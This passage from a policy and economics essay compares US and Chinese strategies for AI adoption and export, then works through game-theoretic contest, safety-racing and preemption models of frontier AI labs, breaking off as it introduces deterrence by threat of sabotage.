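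The disagreement is partly about what to count. The United States is ahead on cloud computing and China on factory robots, but neither directly measures how much companies use frontier AI. Späth mentions a factory run by the carmaker BYD that is 97% autonomous, and an analysis finding that a BYD car costs 15% less to make than a comparable Tesla from Shanghai. But much of that automation is done by robots and guided vehicles, which don't need a frontier model. Victor Seow, a historian who reviewed Ding's book, asks who decides what counts as successful uptake, and warns that technical systems often look more coherent from a distance than they are. A government that sets adoption targets also has a reason to overstate its success.

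### Späth's two contests

Johannes Späth, of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, thinks most countries are competing for the wrong things. The United States and China compete for the best models, the most compute and the best researchers, and for them the loss from coming second grows over time. No other country can secure every layer of the AI stack, however much it spends. The rest compete over the terms on which they depend on others, and over how well they use what they can get. Späth calls this "managed dependency".

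A country's bargaining power depends on the layer. Several companies rent out compute, so a buyer can make them compete for its business or divide it among them. Where there is only one supplier, as in the most advanced lithography, a buyer must accept its terms or go without. A country can sometimes pay to create an alternative supplier. Japan has committed more than $16 billion of public money to Rapidus, a start-up that aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips.

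Späth advises governments to decide what they want AI for before they build data centres. Running an adapted open-weight model for a few public services takes little compute, running complex AI agents takes far more, and training a frontier model takes more still. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. In *The AI Divide* (2026), Winter-Levy and Leicht are more worried that the contest between the two leaders could leave most countries behind.

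Späth is optimistic because open-weight models have tended to catch up with closed ones within three to six months, a pattern he calls a rubber band. He stresses that this pattern comes from the recent past and could end if developers found a way to prevent distillation. Countries that had planned around open models would then be stranded. They would face a similar problem if Chinese labs, which make most of the best open models, stopped publishing weights.

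His two contests are also harder to separate than he suggests. If any country can get nearly the best AI within six months, coming second should not hurt China much either. Coming second would be a serious loss only if the leader could do something irreversible in those six months, and then every other country should worry about the gap too.

### The American export programme

The Trump administration wants American companies to sell the whole AI stack abroad as a package. In March, the U.S. Department of Commerce invited two kinds of proposal (*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). A "pre-set" group of companies offers every layer to any approved buyer. An "on-demand" group forms for one deal and supplies only the layers that deal needs.

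Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* sets out the rules for pre-set groups:

- The package must include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications.
- It meets the test for American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value is of American origin.
- Foreign companies can join, unless they are Chinese or under Chinese control.
- The group must name a target market and the foreign competitors there.

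Approved groups may get faster export licence reviews, introductions to foreign governments and referrals for federal loans. On November 17, 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reported that the department had selected the first 33 packages and would take applications for specific opportunities from November 30. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the companies could include Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

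Those companies need little help finding rich customers. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy rather than just approve deals that the industry would have made anyway. It is impossible to tell from the 33 approvals which it is doing, because an approved package isn't a sale. A better test would be whether the programme produces deals in countries that American companies have neglected, many of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

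The government has money for this. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* notes that the Export-Import Bank offers loans, guarantees and insurance for American technology exports, and that the US International Development Finance Corporation can finance data centres and power plants. The corporation says investment in AI data centres has become the most common request from partner governments.

### What China sells, and who uses it

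China competes with cheap hardware packages and free models. Huawei already supplies telephone networks in many developing countries, so it knows their ministries and engineers. It can offer governments a package of data centres, cloud services, chips, training and maintenance. CSIS points out that a weaker chip can still be attractive as part of an affordable package, and names Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya among the countries where Huawei is building such relationships. But AI chips are scarce in China, so Huawei's exports leave fewer for Chinese labs.

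Open-weight models don't require this sacrifice. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that developers have built more new versions from Chinese models than from American ones. Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular model family. Airbnb's chief executive said its customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen because the model was fast, good and cheap.

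Downloads are weak evidence of use, though. A developer may download a model many times without using it, while a company may download it once and serve millions of people. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that businesses use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a closed model, but the American labs' much higher revenue supports it, even though revenue understates the use of free models. On balance, Chinese models seem to lead among developers who want to adapt a model cheaply, and American models among customers who pay for the best.

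Anthropic also wrote in May that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open release. Moonshot's flagship models have stayed open since then.

### Whether customers can switch

David Sacks wants the world to run on American technology and would count it as winning if 80% of the world did. Whether that would give the United States control depends on what a supplier can do to a customer after the sale, which varies greatly by product.

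| What a country buys | What the supplier can do later | Difficulty of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Nothing to copies already downloaded | Low |
| Closed model, over the internet | Cut off access at once | Low, if another model is good enough |
| Cloud services | Cut off access at once | Medium: the customer must move data and software |
| Chips in its own data centre | Refuse new chips, parts and updates | High: new hardware, and often rewritten software |
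| Full package with maintenance | All of these, and withdraw its engineers | Highest |

CSIS compares AI infrastructure to the Suez Canal. Britain opposed the canal's construction, then bought Egypt's 44% stake in 1875, after British trade had come to depend on the route. But ships had no good alternative to the canal, whereas many companies already use several AI models. Ding calls the idea of an all-American or all-Chinese AI stack fanciful and cites Perplexity, an American company that lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American businesses that try Chinese models often run them on American cloud services, so Beijing has little leverage over those businesses.

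Chips and data centres give a supplier more power, and that power is greatest before delivery. The United States attached security and reporting conditions when it authorised large chip purchases by G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia. Once the chips are running, Washington can still refuse the next order, which matters to a customer that wants to keep up. Huawei is trying to make it easier to switch from Nvidia to its own chips. Its newest AI chips work better with programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software, though customers whose programs still resemble CUDA code could also switch back.

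Supplying a country can therefore bring income, goodwill and some bargaining power, but rarely control. The exception is a country that buys everything from one supplier and lacks the engineers to replace it. Poorer countries are most likely to be in that position.

### If AI does most of the research

The adoption account is weakest if AI comes to do most research itself. Anthropic, like Ding, rejects the idea that the AI race has a finish line, but it considers the intelligence of a country's models more important than adoption and exports. It expects a lead in compute to become a lasting lead in models as AI takes over more of the research. It also thinks a military could put a new AI capability to use "in weeks, not years". But it accepts that China could make up for less intelligent models if it adopted them faster and sold them more widely, provided they were only slightly weaker.

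Simple arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Let L be how many months a country's models trail the frontier, and D how many months its businesses and agencies take to put a new model to use. The AI in use in its economy then trails the frontier by L + D months. Suppose country A has the best models immediately but takes five years to put them to use, while country B gets equally good models seven months later but takes only four years. A's economy is 60 months behind the frontier and B's is 55, so B is ahead in the AI its economy uses.

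Now suppose AI cuts the time needed for adoption to five months in A and four in B. A is then five months behind the frontier, and B is 11 months behind because of the seven-month gap in models. That gap hardly mattered before, but now it decides the outcome. Faster progress at the frontier wouldn't have this effect by itself, because it makes every month of delay matter more, whatever the cause. Early access matters more than fast adoption if adoption becomes quick everywhere or the gap between models grows.

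Ding expects adoption to stay slow. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding also cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to shift to designing its tasks and checking its results. A whole economy would need far longer to make such changes.

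That argument is reasonable for hospitals and armies, but AI research doesn't have to wait for them. A few thousand people at one company can reorganise their work around AI, and METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic is doing so. AI might also supply the engineering skill that Ding's theory treats as scarce. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise this possibility in their review, asking whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. A reader of Ding's newsletter complained that he hardly considers that AI might improve itself.

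Machines, buildings and regulations will still change slowly, even where software changes quickly. In Ukraine, for example, developers can update the software of drones already at the front within weeks. Späth reports that in April 2026 the army captured a position using only unmanned machines, but building the drone industry that made this possible took years.

Anthropic believes that tighter controls on chips and distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the first example, where adoption takes years, a 12-month lead would bring A level with B, and a 24-month lead would put A one year ahead. Such a lead would therefore matter even if Ding is right about how slowly countries adopt new technology.

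## Contest models: how a prize drives speed

How fast rivals develop AI depends partly on what they expect to gain by being ahead. Economists study this with contest models. Each rival chooses how much effort to make, and a contest success function turns everyone's efforts into each rival's chance of winning a prize. In the simplest version, a rival's chance equals its share of the total effort:

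p₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are the two rivals' efforts. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, trace this family of formulas to the economist Gordon Tullock's work in 1980.

### Two rivals and one prize

Let V be the value of the prize, and let c₁ and c₂ be what a unit of effort costs each rival. Rival 1 expects to gain V·p₁ − c₁x₁. It adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to expected winnings, and rival 2 does the same, so

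V·x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₁ and V·x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₂.

If a unit of effort costs each rival 1, each spends V/4. Together they spend half the prize's value, V, although their chances would still be even if both made a tenth of the effort.

Now double rival 2's costs, as denying it chips might do. Dividing one equation by the other shows that rival 1 makes twice as much effort as rival 2, and the rest follows:

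| | Equal costs | Rival 2's costs double |
|---|---|---|
| Rival 1's effort | V/4 | 2V/9 |
| Rival 2's effort | V/4 | V/9 |
| Total effort | V/2 | V/3 |
| Rival 1's chance of winning | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Rival 1's expected gain after costs | V/4 | 4V/9 |
| Rival 2's expected gain after costs | V/4 | V/9 |

When rival 2's costs are double rival 1's, it spends as much money (2V/9 each) but gets half as much effort for it. Rival 1 also reduces its effort by a ninth, because a weaker opponent is easier to beat. Raising a rival's costs therefore slows both sides and improves the favoured side's odds, but here the other side still wins one time in three. Goldman Sachs estimates that compute costs two to four times as much with Chinese chips, so a doubling doesn't seem extreme, although compute is only part of what a lab pays for.

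Both the innovation account and the control account fit into these equations. Methods that double what each unit of effort achieves have the same effect on the contest as halving costs. A rival that values the prize half as much behaves the same as one whose costs have doubled. So if Kyle Chan is right that Beijing cares much less about AGI than the American labs do, it would put less effort into reaching AGI first, even with all the chips it wanted.

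The example assumes that rival 2's higher cost is permanent and that imposing it costs rival 1 nothing. If Chinese substitutes cut rival 2's cost from 2 to 1.5 per unit of effort, rival 1's chance of winning would fall from 67% to 60% and total effort would rise to 0.4V. If retaliatory restrictions on rare earths doubled rival 1's cost too, the odds would return to even and each side would expect to gain V/4, as before any restrictions. The example also leaves out shared danger. One rival's effort harms the other only by reducing its chance of winning the prize, whereas rushed AI development could harm both.

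The amount rivals spend depends on how decisive effort is as well as on what it costs. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses a more general formula that raises each rival's strength to a power, α. When α is close to zero, the contest is a lottery, and when α is very high, a rival that is slightly ahead almost always wins. Two equal rivals in the example would each spend αV/4, so at α = 2 their combined spending would equal the whole prize. In a decisive contest with unequal costs, the weaker side may do better to drop out.

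### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, made safety something that rivals can give up to go faster. Their report became a journal article in 2016. The model works like this:

- Each of n teams has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
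- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI.
- That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The easiest case to solve is when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

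Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Suppose µ = 1, so that dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible gap in capability. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
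| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

As expected, danger grows with enmity and, in these examples, with the number of teams. Surprisingly, it also grows when teams know more about their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and one that knows it is only slightly ahead cuts them to keep its lead.

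However, adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when skill counts for much more than risk-taking. When µ = 4, e = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers that chance from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first powerful AI ends the race and that only its builder's precautions matter. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the model is also static. Each team chooses once, so it can't respond if a rival slows down.

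### Whether more labs add to the danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and its AGI is then more likely to cause a catastrophe.

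In the model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level. After that, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while they keep building, since a rule that bound every firm would relieve the pressure on all of them.

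In this model, limiting compute does not necessarily make AI safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer because firms spend some of the resources on safety. If only a few labs are competing, restricting their access to chips could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

A year earlier, Polborn reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In that model, the danger depends only on the least careful rival, and two rivals are the worst case. The benefit of being slightly less careful shrinks as rivals are added, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. This benefit is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 1/4 with two rivals, 2/9 with three and 3/16 with four. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that two rivals are worse than three only if the rival keenest to win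 values winning less than it fears catastrophe. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could mean human extinction would probably accept that condition.

Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms sometimes release AI too early to get ahead, and sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experiments.

A second competitor makes development more dangerous in both models that Polborn worked on. The models differ on the effect of adding a third and fourth, so economic theory gives no general reason to expect that merging five labs into three would improve safety.

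### Gan's model of racing labs

The most detailed of these models, from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), quantifies both the prize and the danger. It covers three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

In the model, each lab's compute doubles every six months. The lab chooses a fixed share to spend on capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Halving the capability share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to only about 22, because a slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more chips.

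Danger comes from having a very capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Labs that go slowly reach each level knowing more about safety, but they also spend more months exposed to dangerous models. With Gan's main numbers, the benefit of the added knowledge outweighs the harm of the longer exposure.

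A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. If there is none, lab n's chance of winning the commercial prize depends on when it reaches the end of the takeoff, Tₙ, compared with its rivals:

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + e^(−κT₃)).

The constant κ measures how much a head start matters. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so being a year ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, instead of a third of the time. Each lab tries to maximise

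(chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−rTₙ) × (Π·pₙ + B),

where Π is the prize, B is what a surviving lab is worth without it, and r is the cost of waiting, 0.25% a month.

### Why labs race in the model

Gan defines a lab's hurdle as how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before the lab will accept it. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint value, the only loss from delay is the wait itself, so the hurdle is r, or 0.25% a month.

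A racing lab has a much higher hurdle. It counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, because the other two labs bear the rest, so a month's delay must remove three times as much danger before it seems worthwhile. Economists call such a cost to others an externality. Delay also worsens the lab's odds of winning the prize. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's total value, and the full hurdle is

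3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month.

Gan removes each of the two pressures in turn. The table's 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's own.

| | Hurdle, per month | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No externality, contest remains | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
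| No contest, externality remains | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Compute that doubles every six months grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so a research share of 0.06% at that point is still more compute than the lab had in total at the start. The result therefore depends on labs continuing to buy chips at the same pace for nearly six years while using almost none of them for research.

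The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. How much of that gap the contest explains depends on the order in which Gan removes the two pressures:

- If the contest goes first, its removal closes 91% of the gap.
- If the externality goes first, removing the contest afterwards closes 39%.
- The average of the two is 65%.

The order matters because the pressures multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private benefit of speed, including better odds of winning the prize. Neither pressure alone would make labs devote close to half of their compute to research.

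The number of competitors also matters. Two racing labs would take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five would take under 15 months, with an 81% chance. These results assume that the industry's total danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

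### Publishing everything, and slowing down alone

In Gan's model, if all labs published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule on their own. No lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance the shared frontier, bringing everyone's arrival date forward and raising everyone's danger in the same proportion. A lab deciding whether to speed up would then face the same trade-off as the whole industry.

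In Gan's model, open research slows the field, partly because the model assumes that three labs that pool their findings progress no faster than one lab would alone with the same research share. Many people would expect open research to speed up the field, and some supporters of the innovation account want it for that reason. If pooling saved labs from repeating one another's experiments, the frontier could move faster than it does in the model. Gan accepts that in practice labs would publish late or keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read the findings.

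A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. The main reason is that two thirds of the industry is still racing. If the rivals hadn't slowed, the chance would still have fallen to about 61%, so their response adds only about four percentage points to the drop. They slow slightly because, with one competitor out of contention, each expects to win more and so has more to lose in a catastrophe.

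Gan's results are less hopeful than those from UChicago Harris, where a firm that credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down and leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint may make rivals slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with the rest of a surviving lab's value. With the model's main parameter values, a very small act of restraint has no effect on rivals.

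Spending more on safety helps, but labs offset some of the benefit. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, racing labs would put all the rest into research. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan concludes for similar reasons that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which doesn't limit speed, would not slow the race.

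### Scenario values and where the fit fails

Gan calls the numbers an illustrative scenario, and several of the most striking ones are inputs. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their compute on research and chose κ to produce that share. The model therefore can't show that labs will take 18 months, and these choices guaranteed that it would attribute a lot to the contest. Its findings are that waiting costs and the externality can't explain such a fast race on these assumptions, and that a common rule would lengthen the race to 69 months.

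The contest explains less of the gap if the danger is smaller. Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the probability one forecasting group had given for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. In this case, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. The average is 44%, so by that measure the contest matters less than the externality.

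In some cases no value of κ makes labs choose a 50% research share:

- The takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.
- Strict safety checks, including a year's pause, would still leave that chance above about 49%.
- More than about 79% of the danger comes from having capable models and not from training stronger ones.

In a very short takeoff, a lab that races gets through the dangerous months sooner, so the sensible choices are to go almost as slowly as possible or as fast as possible. With Gan's κ held at 0.075, labs go as fast as possible. When the chance of catastrophe is low, the cost of waiting and the externality are enough to push labs past 50% even without a contest.

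That low range is plausible. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10%. Those surveys don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so Gan reasonably expects the right figure for the model to be higher. Still, someone who accepted the survey figures couldn't use this model to argue that the prize causes the race.

The model also leaves out income from customers during the takeoff. A lab that falls behind may lose this income long before anyone wins a final prize, so including it could make restraint more costly. Labs in the model can't change their research share when a rival pulls ahead, which is when one might expect them to take the most risks.

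### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked at how people behave during a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. The rules were as follows:

- A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half.
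- Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.
- The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.
- A winning or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk was the fraction of that player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

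The 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Many were evidently willing to take bad risks. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 points each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later. The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis, a search for patterns they had not committed to testing, so it needs confirmation from a new experiment.

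The clearest pattern was imitation. In a simple regression, players had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen it. The evidence that falling behind led players to choose Unsafe is weaker. In the fullest regression, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third when both players had just chosen Safe, but this barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. In the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, the effects of imitation and position both narrowly missed significance.

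The rules may also have created the effect of falling behind. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose risked almost nothing by choosing Unsafe. A lab behind in a real race would not have that protection if the danger were shared, as in Gan's model.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that real races involve many more actors, as well as regulators and reputations. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. It gives some reason to suspect that one company's risk-taking encourages another's, but no basis for estimating how strong the effect would be among AI labs. A better test would have some participants develop alone and, for those who race, make a setback cost both players their earnings.

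## Preemption: discouraging a rival or disabling it

In the contest models, a rival at a disadvantage usually tries less hard but stays in the race. Preemption aims to remove it from the race altogether. The term has an economic sense, in which a company acts first to make competing look unprofitable so that its rival gives up, and a military sense, in which a state acts first to disable its rival.

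Strategists also distinguish preemptive attacks, which respond to an imminent threat such as an army massing at the border, from preventive attacks, which remove a threat that might arrive years later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. An attack on a rival's AI project would usually be preventive too, because the dangerous AI wouldn't exist yet.

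### When a slight lead is enough

In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, asked how far ahead a company must be before its rival quits. One of their models works much like a board game:

- Two companies race to a finish, and the first to arrive wins a prize. If both arrive in the same turn, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.
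- In each turn, a company can stop, move one step or move two. Two steps in one turn cost more than twice as much as one.
- Both choose at the same time, and then each sees where the other is.

Suppose the prize is worth 20, a slow move (one step) costs 1 and a fast move (two steps) costs 3. Working backwards from the finish gives these results when the leader has four steps left:

| Steps left | What the companies do | Leader's expected gain | Follower's expected gain |
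|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | Both move fast to the end | 4 (level) | 4 (level) |
| 4 and 5 | Leader moves fast 25% of the time, otherwise slowly; follower quits 92% of the time, otherwise moves fast | 14.9 | 0 |
| 4 and 6 | Leader moves slowly; follower quits | 16 | 0 |

When the companies are level, each spends 6 for an even chance of winning 20. A company two steps behind quits, because a fast move would cost it 3 and still leave it behind. A company one step behind could catch up if the leader moved slowly, so the leader sometimes moves fast to discourage the attempt. The follower catches up in the next turn only about 6% of the time. A one-step lead nearly quadruples a company's expected gain.

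When the prize doubles, the leader moves fast more often, 79% of the time, and the follower's chance of staying in falls from 8% to under 5%. Fudenberg and colleagues' own formula gives this result, although they write that a larger prize makes the follower try harder. A larger prize does make a follower one step behind start fighting further from the finish.

A lead makes a rival quit only if the rival can see it. If the companies could check on each other twice as often, making moves half the size, the follower would quit once it was more than half a step behind. As the delay in seeing a rival's progress approaches zero, so does the lead needed to make the follower quit.

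The follower may drop out even when luck could let it win. In another of their models, discovery is partly random, but a company's chance of making it grows with experience. Both companies lose money at first, and the market can't support both for the whole race. The leader will be first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a competitor, and the follower will then have to leave. Since both can foresee this, the follower leaves at the start, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

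This hasn't happened in frontier AI. Labs well behind the leaders are still racing, and several Chinese ones raised record sums this year. One likely reason is that the argument applies only where two competitors can't both make a profit. Anthropic and OpenAI each have annualised revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, so a lab can earn substantial revenue without being first.

### How a follower can leapfrog

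Followers also stay in when they have a realistic chance of becoming the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show how this can happen when a race has two stages, such as a basic breakthrough and then a finished product. Suppose the product is worth 100, research costs each company 20 a year, and each stage takes a company two years on average, however long it has been trying. Ignoring interest, the expected gains are as follows:

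- A company alone in the second stage expects 100 − 40 = 60.
- Two companies in the second stage finish in a year on average, so each expects 50 − 20 = 30.
- A company still in the first stage when its rival reaches the second has an even chance of getting there in time to share the race. It expects 15 − 20 = −5, so it quits.
- While both are in the first stage, each has an even chance of making the breakthrough and being left alone. Each expects 30 − 20 = 10, so both compete.

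In the preemption model, a company that started late can make the first-stage breakthrough before an early starter and drive it out. Reasoning models resemble such a breakthrough, and OpenAI developed them first. Its rivals stayed in the race because they could copy the approach within months, whereas a company in the preemption model has to make the breakthrough itself. Each new method also gives followers another chance to overtake the leader.

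Secrecy helps followers too, because a leader that can't see a rival's progress may move slowly while the rival catches up. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models a race in which companies keep their progress secret. In this model, wasteful duplication is likely in the early stages, and stronger patent rights don't necessarily lead companies to disclose more.

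By contrast, a leader who wants rivals to quit benefits from showing its lead without showing how it got there. METR's report on Anthropic had roughly that effect, because it gave the estimate of a doubled pace without most of the evidence. The estimate could also encourage rivals by showing them that such a pace is possible.

### Capacity as a commitment

A company can also discourage rivals by buying equipment. Holt and Scheffman (1988), in *Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust*, explain why a threat alone wouldn't be enough. In their example, the market price is 10 minus twice the total output. An established company and a possible newcomer each pay 4 to make a unit. The newcomer can make at most one unit and has a fixed cost of 1.

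The established company threatens to keep selling 1.5 units if the newcomer enters. The price would then be 5, and the newcomer would only break even, so it would stay out if it believed the threat. But the newcomer enters because it knows that, once it has entered, the established company would earn more by selling one unit at a price of 6.

Now suppose the established company first spends 4 on two units of new equipment, which it can't resell and which cut its running cost to 2 per unit. If the newcomer enters, its choices look like this:

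| Its output | Price | Revenue minus running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |

Selling 1.5 units is now its best response, so the newcomer stays out. The company then sells two units at 6 and makes 2.5 after fixed costs. Without the investment it would have shared the market and made 0.5.

The purchase deters entry because it is irreversible. If the company could resell unused equipment for half what it paid, its best response to entry would be to make 1.25 units and sell the equipment it didn't need. The price would be 5.5, and the newcomer would make a profit of 0.5.

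Michael Spence set out the basic mechanism in 1977, but in his version companies held idle capacity as a warning to potential rivals. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Avinash Dixit showed that this result depended on a threat the company wouldn't carry out. Dixit (1979) stresses that a company's actions before entry matter because they change what the newcomer expects to happen after entry. Unlike the companies in Spence's version, the one in the example above uses all its new equipment when nobody enters.

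AI chips don't meet the condition well at the moment. They are easy to resell or rent out, and rents are rising, so a company that decided not to fight a newcomer could recover much of its money. A cloud company could rent the chips to the newcomer. Buildings and power connections are harder to sell for another use, but buildings made up only about 15% of the estimated cost of the Ulanqab data centre.

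Chips also age quickly. If they last three years, the commitment weakens as they age unless the company keeps buying more, and a newcomer that waits can start with better ones. But their short lives may also protect established companies. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) point out in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* that newcomers could buy long-lasting assets at fire-sale prices after the telecoms bust of 2001. They argue that surplus AI chips won't offer the same opportunity, so today's leaders could keep their position even if they have overbuilt.

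Long-term contracts come closer to what Spence and Dixit described. CoBank's *Why the AI capex cycle may just be beginning* reports that Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud services in return for 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. Holt and Scheffman say one way to turn running costs into fixed ones is a "take-or-pay" contract, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. A lab with such a contract has a strong reason to keep serving customers at low prices when a competitor appears, unless it can pass the capacity on to someone else.

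A lab needs spare capacity to threaten a price war, and Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve. For now, large orders probably hurt competitors mainly by making chips scarcer and more expensive. Holt and Scheffman describe companies that deliberately overbuy an input to hurt competitors in this way, but an ordinary shortage has the same effect on a newcomer.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

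States can do more than discourage each other. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when their paper came out. They argue that the threat of sabotage will stop any state from trying to build superintelligence alone:

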